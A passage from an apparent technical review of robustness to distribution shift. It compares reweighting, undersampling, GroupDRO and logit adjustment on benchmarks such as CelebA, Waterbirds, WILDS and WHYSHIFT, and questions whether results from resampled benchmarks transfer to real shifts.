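w = argmax over ‖w‖ = 1 of minᵢ yᵢ(w · xᵢ)

The group weights don't appear in this formula. The result depends on the examples closest to the boundary, so giving an example ten times the weight, or copying it ten times, doesn't change the result. Removing examples can change it.

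The largest margin should favour the spurious feature because using that feature leaves fewer examples to memorize. Sagawa and colleagues say a classifier memorizes an example when it fits it using the noise peculiar to that example, which it has to do whenever its main feature gets the example wrong. Memorizing requires larger weights, and the largest-margin classifier is the one that fits all the examples with the smallest weights. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the n_min counterexamples, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize a fixed fraction of all n examples. Up to constants, the squared size of the weights is at most n_min/σ² for the spurious feature and at least n/σ² for the core feature, where σ² measures the size of the noise.

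Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, a d_sc of 0.95, and balanced labels and attributes. The spurious feature always shows the attribute correctly, while the core feature points to the wrong label 16% of the time, as it does when its noise has a standard deviation of 1. A model that relies on the spurious feature must memorize the 50 counterexamples, while one that relies on the core feature must memorize about 160 examples. Undersampling to 25 examples per group keeps all 50 counterexamples, but the core feature now points to the wrong label in only about 16 of the 100 remaining examples, so relying on it requires less memorization.

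In this simplified count, the two features have equal totals when 16% of the examples are counterexamples, a d_sc of 0.84. When d_sc is lower, the core feature has the lower total and undersampling only loses data. This fits the rule that ERM is good enough for mild shifts. The turning point also depends on the features' availability, because a noisier core feature or a clearer spurious one moves it towards weaker correlations.

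Sagawa and colleagues proved that a sufficiently overparameterized model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, but the proof requires a spurious feature with almost no noise and at most one counterexample in 2,001 training examples. In their simulations of a milder correlation, with 10% counterexamples and an r of 100, reweighted models with many parameters had a worst-group error of about 55%, while the best smaller model had 28.5%. Adding parameters did no harm when the groups were the same size.

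Many of the tasks built by Jiang and Teney are in the overparameterized range even though they use only linear classifiers. ResNet18 turns a photograph into 512 numbers, and a linear classifier with 512 weights and an intercept can almost always fit 200 or 500 examples perfectly. The results show the expected pattern:

| Tasks and network | ERM | GroupDRO | Oversampling | Undersampling | Logit adjustment |
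|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet18 | 57.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 | 49.8 | 53.1 |
| CelebA, CLIP | 49.1 | 45.7 | 45.8 | 41.6 | 41.4 |
| MetaShift, ResNet18 | 47.1 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 40.5 |
| MetaShift, CLIP | 35.6 | 33.4 | 33.2 | 28.3 | 28.0 |

Undersampling beats oversampling by 2.6 to 5.0 points. GroupDRO and oversampling never differ by more than 0.2 points, which suggests that they are nearly equivalent in these tasks. Both improve on ERM by 2 to 5 points, although the theory predicts no improvement in the limit. This is probably because Jiang and Teney penalize large weights, which keeps the classifier away from that limit.

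### When the smallest group is tiny

Undersampling is a poor choice when it leaves very little data. With n = 200 and a d_sc of 0.95, each small group has five examples, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 20 for training. Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA result doesn't cover this case, because their smallest group had 1,387 photographs.

For such training sets, the selector's rules recommend logit adjustment, which keeps all the examples and requires a wider margin for those from small groups. Jiang and Teney point out that this agrees with *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021), which interprets existing algorithms as remedies for two known ways training goes wrong. According to Jiang and Teney, that analysis favours logit adjustment over undersampling when the small groups have few different examples. It also implies that undersampling can handle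 more kinds of shift than oversampling but does worse when the smallest group is tiny. When the selector chose only between these two, n and d_sc mattered most, and they largely determine the size of that group.

*Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) explains the wider margin in terms of two problems, geometric skew and statistical skew. Geometric skew is the problem described above, in which a model relies on the spurious feature because there are so few counterexamples to memorize. Statistical skew arises because training for a limited time leaves a model dependent on any feature that correlated with the label. Raising the weight of rare examples corrects only the statistical skew, so a robust classifier needs a much larger margin for the small groups than for the large ones.

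However, a classifier that fits all the examples can meet any fixed extra margin by scaling up its weights enough, which changes none of its answers. Logit adjustment therefore also depends on limiting the weights, for example with a penalty or early stopping. This may partly explain why its results are less consistent than those of undersampling. It is the best fixed choice in both rows with CLIP but the second worst of the five algorithms on CelebA with ResNet18.

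Jiang and Teney cite a 2021 study by Idrissi and colleagues, *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, to support balancing the classes when a training set has only a label imbalance. They also use it to justify limiting the selector to simple algorithms. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2024) also supports that choice. Selective mixup blends pairs of training examples that meet some condition, such as having different labels, and this selection also changes how often each group appears. On Waterbirds, the best version of the method did no better than sampling all four groups equally without blending.

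Their figures also show why balancing the classes isn't enough when there is a spurious correlation. Sampling waterbirds and landbirds equally removes the label imbalance, but the four groups then make up 48%, 2%, 3% and 47% of the training images, and d_sc is still 0.95. Pairing birds of different types on the same background breaks the correlation because both types then occur equally often on each background, even though land remains the more common background.

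### Untuned algorithms and a missing comparison

The rules hold for algorithms with identical, untuned settings. Jiang and Teney allow no tuning because it would require test-like data, which the user may not have. This restriction is consistent, but it affects the ranking. On the CelebA hair-colour data, for example, GroupDRO beat ERM only with a much stronger penalty on large weights. A rule that ranks undersampling above GroupDRO could reverse if each algorithm had settings that suited it.

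*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for studying provenance shift, takes the opposite approach. In provenance shift, the correlation between the label and the data's source changes between training and use. The toolkit's evaluation fixes the strength of this correlation in training and varies it in the test, up to a complete reversal. It tries 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm on each dataset, then runs the best combination with five random seeds. This compares the algorithms more fairly at one training correlation, but a user has to repeat the comparison for another dataset, which a selector would make unnecessary.

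Jiang and Teney describe a simpler way to reuse past results, which Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun proposed in 2024. This method finds existing benchmarks that resemble the new dataset and picks the algorithm that did best on them, but it covers only spurious correlations. The nearest-neighbour selector is a related idea, and on CelebA with ResNet18 it beat always undersampling by only half a point.

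The baselines that Jiang and Teney describe do not include choosing an algorithm by its error on held-back data, although their own assumptions allow it. A researcher who has the group labels that most of the algorithms need can hold back some examples from each group, train all five algorithms on the rest and compare their errors on the held-back examples. In a resampled task, these examples come from the same groups as the test set, so the researcher can use them to estimate the worst-group error directly even though the proportions differ. With linear probing, training five models takes little time. The method would work poorly for a group of five examples, because holding back two would leave three for training and give almost no information about the error rate. With 50 or more examples per group, it could well choose better than the selector, and it would work for algorithms and attributes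 that were absent from the selector's training data.

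## Whether the results carry over to shifts that were not constructed

Suppose someone has a few hundred scans from one hospital, wants a classifier for another, and reads that undersampling works best under severe shifts. That finding comes from resampled photographs of celebrities. Applying it to the scans requires four assumptions:

1. The annotated attributes are the ones that matter.
2. Only the shares of the groups change, and the examples within each group look the same.
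3. The degrees of shift in the constructed tasks cover those that occur in use.
4. A method that ranks high on one dataset also ranks high on others.

### Attributes that nobody recorded

For the WILDS datasets, researchers know where the training and test data come from but not everything that differs between them. Jeon and colleagues used three of them: iWildCam (camera-trap photographs), fMoW (satellite images from different periods and regions) and Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals). They name some of the shifts, such as new camera locations in iWildCam and some animal species being more common than others, but say there may be others that go unnoticed. Balancing the hospitals in Camelyon17 would not identify which difference between them misleads a model.

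Even when researchers have recorded an attribute on which accuracy depends, balancing it may not help much. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, with the region as the attribute. Earlier work had found that image models do much worse on photographs from non-Western regions. To measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from a spurious correlation, Bell and colleagues train one model with ERM and another with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

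K = log [P(labels | inputs, reweighted model) / P(labels | inputs, ERM model)]

K is high if reweighting helps the worst group a lot. It is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds but low for Dollar Street. Three methods that Bell and colleagues considered for Dollar Street also had nearly the same worst-group accuracy, from 58.65% to 59.25%. Region matters in Dollar Street, but apparently not mainly as a misleading clue to what the object is.

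### Shifts that change more than the group shares

The clearest evidence against the second assumption comes from census and traffic records. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WHYSHIFT, a benchmark built from five tabular datasets, and compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. The comparisons included training on data about people in California and testing on data about people in Puerto Rico.

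Their analysis divides each drop in accuracy into a part due to a change in P(X) and a part due to a change in P(Y | X). To separate the two, it compares source and target where they have similar inputs. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of an input in source and target, its weight is:

s(x) ∝ p(x)·q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The weight is close to zero for inputs that are rare in either California or Puerto Rico. If people with the same recorded age, education and occupation have a different chance of earning over $50,000 in one than in the other, the difference counts as a change in P(Y | X).

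Shifts in P(Y | X) accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The paper's introduction gives 80% as the share of pairs "primarily" affected in this way. The next table shows the seven pairs that Liu and colleagues present in detail. R² measures how well a configuration's accuracy on the source predicts its accuracy on the target, with 1 being perfect.

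| Prediction and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y \| X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
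| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by resampling, drawing 80% of the source data from the younger group and reversing the proportions in the target. In the terms used for CelebA, d_cs is 0.8 in training and 0.2 in the test. None of the drop comes from a change in P(Y | X), and configurations that do better on the source usually do better on the target as well. In the accident task, however, accuracy in California predicts almost nothing about accuracy in Oregon, so anyone who studied only the resampled task would overestimate how reliably raising ordinary accuracy improves robustness.

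Liu and colleagues counted only pairs with a large drop, so the 87.2% figure describes shifts that were already harmful. Many of the 169 pairs also share a source state, so they are not independent. Liu and colleagues expect changes in P(Y | X) to be rarer in images and text, where the input contains most of what determines the label. For example, a photograph usually shows whether someone is blond, while a census record leaves out local wages and the cost of living. They make an exception for data with severe labelling noise, which could include CivilComments.

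Resampling can also reproduce some changes in P(Y | X). For example, changing only the label shares multiplies the odds of a label by the same factor for every input. But the change between California and Puerto Rico was uneven, and was large among college-educated people in management, business and education jobs. To imitate this by resampling, a researcher would have to choose education and occupation as attributes, which requires knowing in advance that the change depends on them.

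Shifts between demographic groups in one dataset were milder. Liu and colleagues trained on the largest group and tested on the smallest, for example on white men and non-white women in the Adult income dataset. They measured relative regret, which is how much higher the resulting error is than the lowest error that any model of the same type could reach on the target:

relative regret = (target error of the source-trained model / lowest possible target error) − 1

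With errors of 30% and 20%, the regret would be 50%. The regret was small on all five demographic benchmarks tested, which suggests the relation between features and label was much the same in both groups. The second assumption is therefore more plausible for a change in who appears in the data than for a change of location.

In WHYSHIFT, methods designed for imbalanced data and for fairness did about as well as XGBoost, the standard tree-based method they built on. This fits the diagnosis, since reweighting the source data can't reproduce a relation that holds only in the target. Liu and colleagues found that a small amount of validation data from the target helped a lot.

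### Shifts outside the tested range

Jiang and Teney state the third assumption explicitly. They expect their algorithm selector to generalize to new shifts within the range of its training tasks and offer no guarantee beyond it. Some existing datasets are close to the edge of that range or outside it.

In CXRMultisite, the chest X-rays from two hospitals, one of the four groups makes up 88.5% of the training data. In the CelebA settings that change only one degree, no group can make up more than half of the training set. In the random settings, if every permitted combination is equally likely, the chance that some group has a share larger than t, for t of at least 0.5, is:

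4(1 − t)³

A random setting has about an 8% chance of containing a group as dominant as the largest in Waterbirds (73%), but only a 0.6% chance of containing one as dominant as the largest in CXRMultisite. Among 30 random settings, we would expect two or three of the first kind and probably none of the second. Hospital data is often dominated by one group in this way, because most patients don't have the disease in question.

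Training-set size is another limit. Jiang and Teney's largest CelebA tasks have 3,000 training examples, while the 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues use have between 2,276 and 338,134. A rule that recommends logit adjustment for "few" examples gives little guidance on the larger of these datasets, where a group can be a tiny share of the data and still contain hundreds of examples.

Other shifts have no suitable degree. For example, the test cameras in iWildCam don't occur in the training data, and the selector has no input that describes this.

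Jiang and Teney call evaluation on real-world tasks such as WILDS a crucial next step and leave it to future work. The easiest start would be the WILDS version of CivilComments, using one identity at a time and the data's existing proportions. However, the text selector also learned from CivilComments, so success there would be weak evidence that it works on a new source. Camelyon17 would be a harder and more informative test, because its labels are binary but its shift is a change of hospital, which the degrees don't measure.

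### Algorithms on 12 existing datasets

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best on validation data and repeated it with three random seeds. They trained more than 10,000 models in total. In their main comparison, the attributes were unknown in both training and validation data, so methods that normally balance groups could only balance labels.

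The 12 datasets are a useful test of whether method rankings hold because they were not all built the same way, although Waterbirds and CXRMultisite are also constructed. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. CRT, like DFR, retrains a network's last layer on balanced data.

| Dataset | Shifts assigned | ERM | GroupDRO | CRT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | correlation, attribute, label | 69.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
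| CelebA | correlation, label | 57.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.7 |
| CXRMultisite | correlation, attribute, label | 50.1 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 60.8 |
| MetaShift | correlation | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 |
| CheXpert | attribute, label | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
| CivilComments | attribute, label | 63.2 | 61.5 | 67.8 | 64.4 |
| MIMICNotes | label | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.2 |
| MultiNLI | attribute | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 |
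| MIMIC-CXR | attribute | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| NICO++ | attribute, label, unseen | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| ImageNetBG | unseen | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
| Living17 | unseen | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.3 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing algorithms help with spurious correlation and label imbalance, but help little with attribute imbalance and not at all with attribute values missing from training. In a separate experiment, retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under label imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when attribute values were missing.

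The results for spurious correlation are less clear than this summary suggests. DFR has the best average, 6.3 points above ERM, but all of the gain comes from CheXpert, Waterbirds, CelebA and CXRMultisite, which all have label imbalance. DFR improves on ERM by 11 to 34 points on those four datasets and loses about half a point on average on the other eight. On MetaShift, the only dataset classified as having a spurious correlation and no other shift, DFR does slightly worse than ERM, and the best method gains only 3 points. Since the methods could balance only labels in this comparison, part of their apparent success against spurious correlation probably comes from correcting label imbalance.

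Jeon and colleagues found that hand-designed image alterations help with unseen data. The finding about missing attribute values doesn't contradict this, because the only augmentation method Yang and colleagues list is Mixup, which blends training examples.

The method for choosing a model's settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. On six of the datasets, choosing settings by overall validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average, 15 points below that of the best possible choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worst label value reduced this gap to 1.8 points and needed no attribute annotations. Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning more of their positive predictions were wrong for some label. A ranking by worst-group error may therefore mislead a clinic that wants to avoid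 false alarms.

### Whether benchmarks agree with one another

Bell and colleagues tested the fourth assumption directly. They used results published by Yang and colleagues to calculate how the worst-group accuracies of 22 methods correlate between datasets. The correlation was only mild between CelebA and Waterbirds, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. Their main example is DFR, which was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

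That example depends on which results one uses. In the main comparison by Yang and colleagues, DFR is the best method on both Waterbirds and NICO++. Across the 17 methods reported there, the correlation between the two datasets is about 0.4, but without DFR it is about −0.1, so the apparent agreement depends on a single method. Some of the disagreement may also be noise. Several methods score exactly 25.0% or 33.3% on NICO++ with no variation between seeds, which suggests that the worst group has only a few test photographs.

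Bell and colleagues report similar disagreement between the WILDS datasets. That evidence is weaker because, according to Yang and colleagues, the original WILDS comparison covered only four methods. With four data points, a correlation can easily be high or low by chance.

Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for deciding which benchmarks to trust. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and a benchmark should agree most with others that have a similar K. ImageNetBG fails all three. MultiNLI fails the third, as does a dataset of animals and plants that Bell and colleagues made as a check. The MultiNLI result is questionable because the agreement test seems to compare values of K from text and image networks, which Bell and colleagues later say can't be compared.

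They then suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating its K, finding the benchmark with the closest K and using the method that did best there. The table compares this with two fixed choices, GroupDRO (the best on average over all benchmarks) and resampling with equal group sizes (the best over the valid ones). The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent.

| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
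|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored-MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

Bell and colleagues report that using the closest benchmark to choose a method gives the best result on five of the eight datasets, but one of these is a tie and most of the gains are tiny. On MetaShift, this approach does nearly 8 points worse than resampling, and always resampling does better on average. The gain on Waterbirds is also less impressive because its closest benchmark is Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues made with different backgrounds.

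Jiang and Teney object that this approach requires training runs on the new dataset. Their selector doesn't, but it too was only slightly better than a well-chosen fixed algorithm on new pictures. Neither study gives much reason to expect that a description of the shift will identify the best method for an unfamiliar dataset.

Bell and colleagues also oppose any use of CelebA for benchmarks, because its *Male* attribute records an outside annotator's binary judgement of gender. This objection is about whether the data is acceptable to use, and it would apply even if results on CelebA perfectly predicted results elsewhere.

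### Constructed and uncontrolled data in the same study

Jeon and colleagues tested the same methods on their five controlled datasets and on iWildCam, fMoW and Camelyon17. They conclude that the results on the two kinds of data agree, since augmentation and pretraining improve robustness on both. The first row of the table gives ResNet18's average accuracy in percent, and the other rows give differences from it in percentage points. AugMix combines several altered versions of each image.

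| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Uncontrolled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Uncontrolled, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 62.4 | 53.9 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| ImageNet augmentation | +6.8 | −5.1 | −1.0 | +4.8 |
| AugMix | +6.6 | −1.9 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| RandAugment | +9.0 | −2.0 | +3.8 | +6.7 |
| AutoAugment | +7.2 | −1.8 | +4.3 | +8.7 |
| GroupDRO | +0.8 | −5.7 | −0.3 | +2.8 |
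| PnD | +5.7 | −3.9 | −3.9 | −1.3 |
| ViT | −12.9 | −3.4 | −3.0 | +9.3 |

The conclusion about pretraining is sound, because pretraining raised the accuracy of all 20 trained networks and methods on both kinds of data. But the conclusion about augmentation holds only with pretraining. Without pretraining, the four augmentation methods are the best four on the controlled data, but all of them fall below plain ResNet18 on the uncontrolled data. Three trail it by about 2 points, which is within the reported spread, so they may be no worse than ResNet18, but the gains of 7 to 9 points seen on the controlled data have disappeared.

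Without pretraining, ten of the 16 training methods beat ResNet18 on the controlled data, compared with two on the uncontrolled data, both by about half a point or less. Only one method, a version of CausIRL, beat it on both datasets. The rank correlation between controlled and uncontrolled results for all 20 networks and methods (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) is about 0.29 without pretraining and 0.54 with it. Even with pretraining, ViT goes from one of the weaker choices on the controlled data to the best on the uncontrolled data.

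The size of the training sets is a likely reason for the reversal. Altered copies help most when there are few images, and the WILDS training sets are far larger than most of the controlled ones. Some alterations may also remove useful information, which would explain why Wiles and colleagues found random colour changes harmful on the tissue slides. Neither explanation accounts for the large gains from augmentation on the same uncontrolled data after pretraining.

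The comparison can't test the claim that spurious correlation dominates other shifts. Jeon and colleagues describe iWildCam and fMoW as combinations of scarce and missing attribute values, without a spurious correlation, and they don't list the shifts in Camelyon17.

### When the resampled set is only part of the training data

The degrees of shift describe all the training data of a network trained from scratch. A pretrained network has also been trained on a large collection with different proportions, which researchers usually can't measure. If someone trains only a linear classifier on its output, the resampled set determines how the classifier combines existing features but not which features exist. A d_sc of 0.95 may do little harm if the network already represents hair colour clearly, but a lot if it doesn't.

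More varied pretraining data seems to help. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy consistently improved when they replaced the usual ImageNet collection with a larger version, and improved further with SWAG. But more data can also introduce shortcuts, such as the watermarks CLIP learned to use to recognize cartons.

Zero-shot models choose from a list of possible answers for an image without any training on the task, so their accuracy is the same under every constructed shift, however the training set is resampled. Jeon and colleagues tested seven such models, counting two sizes of CLIP separately. The table gives their accuracy in percent, using the prompt that worked best on each dataset.

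| Model | Five controlled datasets | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 78.9 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| CLIP, large | 86.2 | 13.7 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 71.0 | 1.9 | 18.2 | 68.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88.2 | 4.6 | 16.3 | 51.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.6 | 9.9 | 10.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.6 | 43.4 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.6 | 51.8 | 25.6 | 58.1 |

On average, these models match a pretrained ResNet18 on the controlled datasets (82.3% compared with 81.5%) but reach only about half its accuracy on the uncontrolled ones (32.2% compared with 61.6%). LLaVA-1.5 drops from the highest average on the controlled data to the lowest on the uncontrolled data, while GPT-4o rises from fifth of seven to first. Both sizes of CLIP learned nothing usable for Camelyon17, where guessing would get half of the answers right.

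Even these figures are optimistic, because Jeon and colleagues picked the best prompt after seeing the results. For LLaVA-1.5 on the dSprites shapes, accuracy ranged from 49% to 86% depending on the prompt's wording. Some failures may come from the labels rather than from any shift. On the clothing dataset, GPT-4o scored near chance, while LLaVA-1.5 reached 91%. The label separates skirts from other garments, but one of the prompts asks whether the person is wearing a dress.

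GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several generations of models have followed it, so its scores should not be taken to show what zero-shot models can do in 2026. In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Kimi and somewhat newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5, to annotate 2,000 faces, and compared the answers with those of human annotators. This measures agreement with people about what a picture shows, not robustness to a shift in training data.

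A balanced test set is useful for zero-shot models, even though the constructed training set isn't. Researchers can use it to check whether a model recognizes blond men as reliably as blond women. If the model doesn't, the cause is in the pretraining data or the prompt.

### Re-split driving scenes and newly collected faces

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) re-splits about 45,000 driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to test models that predict how road users will move. It calculates a property of each scene and holds back the scenes at one extreme for testing. Unlike the resampling design, this method doesn't need binary attributes or groups, and defining another property can add another kind of shift. However, the sensors and recording methods are the same in training and test, so the benchmark doesn't test how well models handle a new sensor.

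They trained four models and a naive baseline that takes neither the map nor other road users as input. The final-position error is the distance between the true end point and the closest of six predicted end points. The table shows the average change in this error and in the collision rate from familiar to held-back scenes.

| Held-back scenes | Final-position error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
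| Random scenes (no shift) | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Unusual road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The severity of a shift depends on the measure. Of the three shifts, the safety-relevant scenes have the smallest increase in position error but the largest increase in collisions. In the shift with many irrelevant road users, the researchers also remove those road users from the test scenes, so part of the increase in error may come from this editing.

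Navarro and colleagues score models on quality (performance relative to the naive baseline) and stability (performance relative to the same model without a shift). The two scores rank the models in nearly opposite order. Wayformer has the best quality score overall, and the naive baseline has the best stability score because it has little accuracy to lose. The quality ranking is fairly consistent across the three shifts. Wayformer leads on two and is a close second on the other, and SceneTransformer is always the weakest of the four models. This consistency gives some support to the fourth assumption, but the evidence comes from four models, each trained once per benchmark.

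The stability score also depends on how difficult the scenes are, not just on how robust the model is. The naive baseline scores 1.19 on unusual road layouts, which makes it look better with the shift than without one. The score is this high because both the familiar and the held-back scenes in that split are easier for the baseline than randomly chosen ones.

For Face4FairShifts, Lin and colleagues collected 100,000 face images in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They took the 30,000 photographs from CelebA but had every image in the dataset annotated again by at least three people, keeping the majority label. Correlations between attributes differ from style to style, so moving from photographs to sketches changes both how common each group is and what its faces look like.

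Six methods were trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. When the label was whether a person is elderly, average accuracy was between 88% and 90% for every method, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 4% to 46%. Few of the people are elderly, so a model can be accurate while missing most of them. For gender, ERM reached 79% and GroupDRO only 56%. GroupDRO did just as badly on FairFace, which contains ordinary photographs, so poor settings are a more likely explanation than the change of style.

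Face4FairShifts would also allow a direct test of the assumption that only group shares change. A researcher could draw a training set with chosen degrees of shift from the photographs, then test the trained model on two balanced sets, one of photographs and one of art. The result on photographs would measure the effect of the proportions, and the difference between the two results would measure the additional effect of a new appearance. If the best method for the photographs is also the best for the art at several degrees of shift, its ranking does not depend on the groups looking the same in training and test. But a change from photographs to art is unusual, so someone with scans from two hospitals would have to repeat the experiment with scans.
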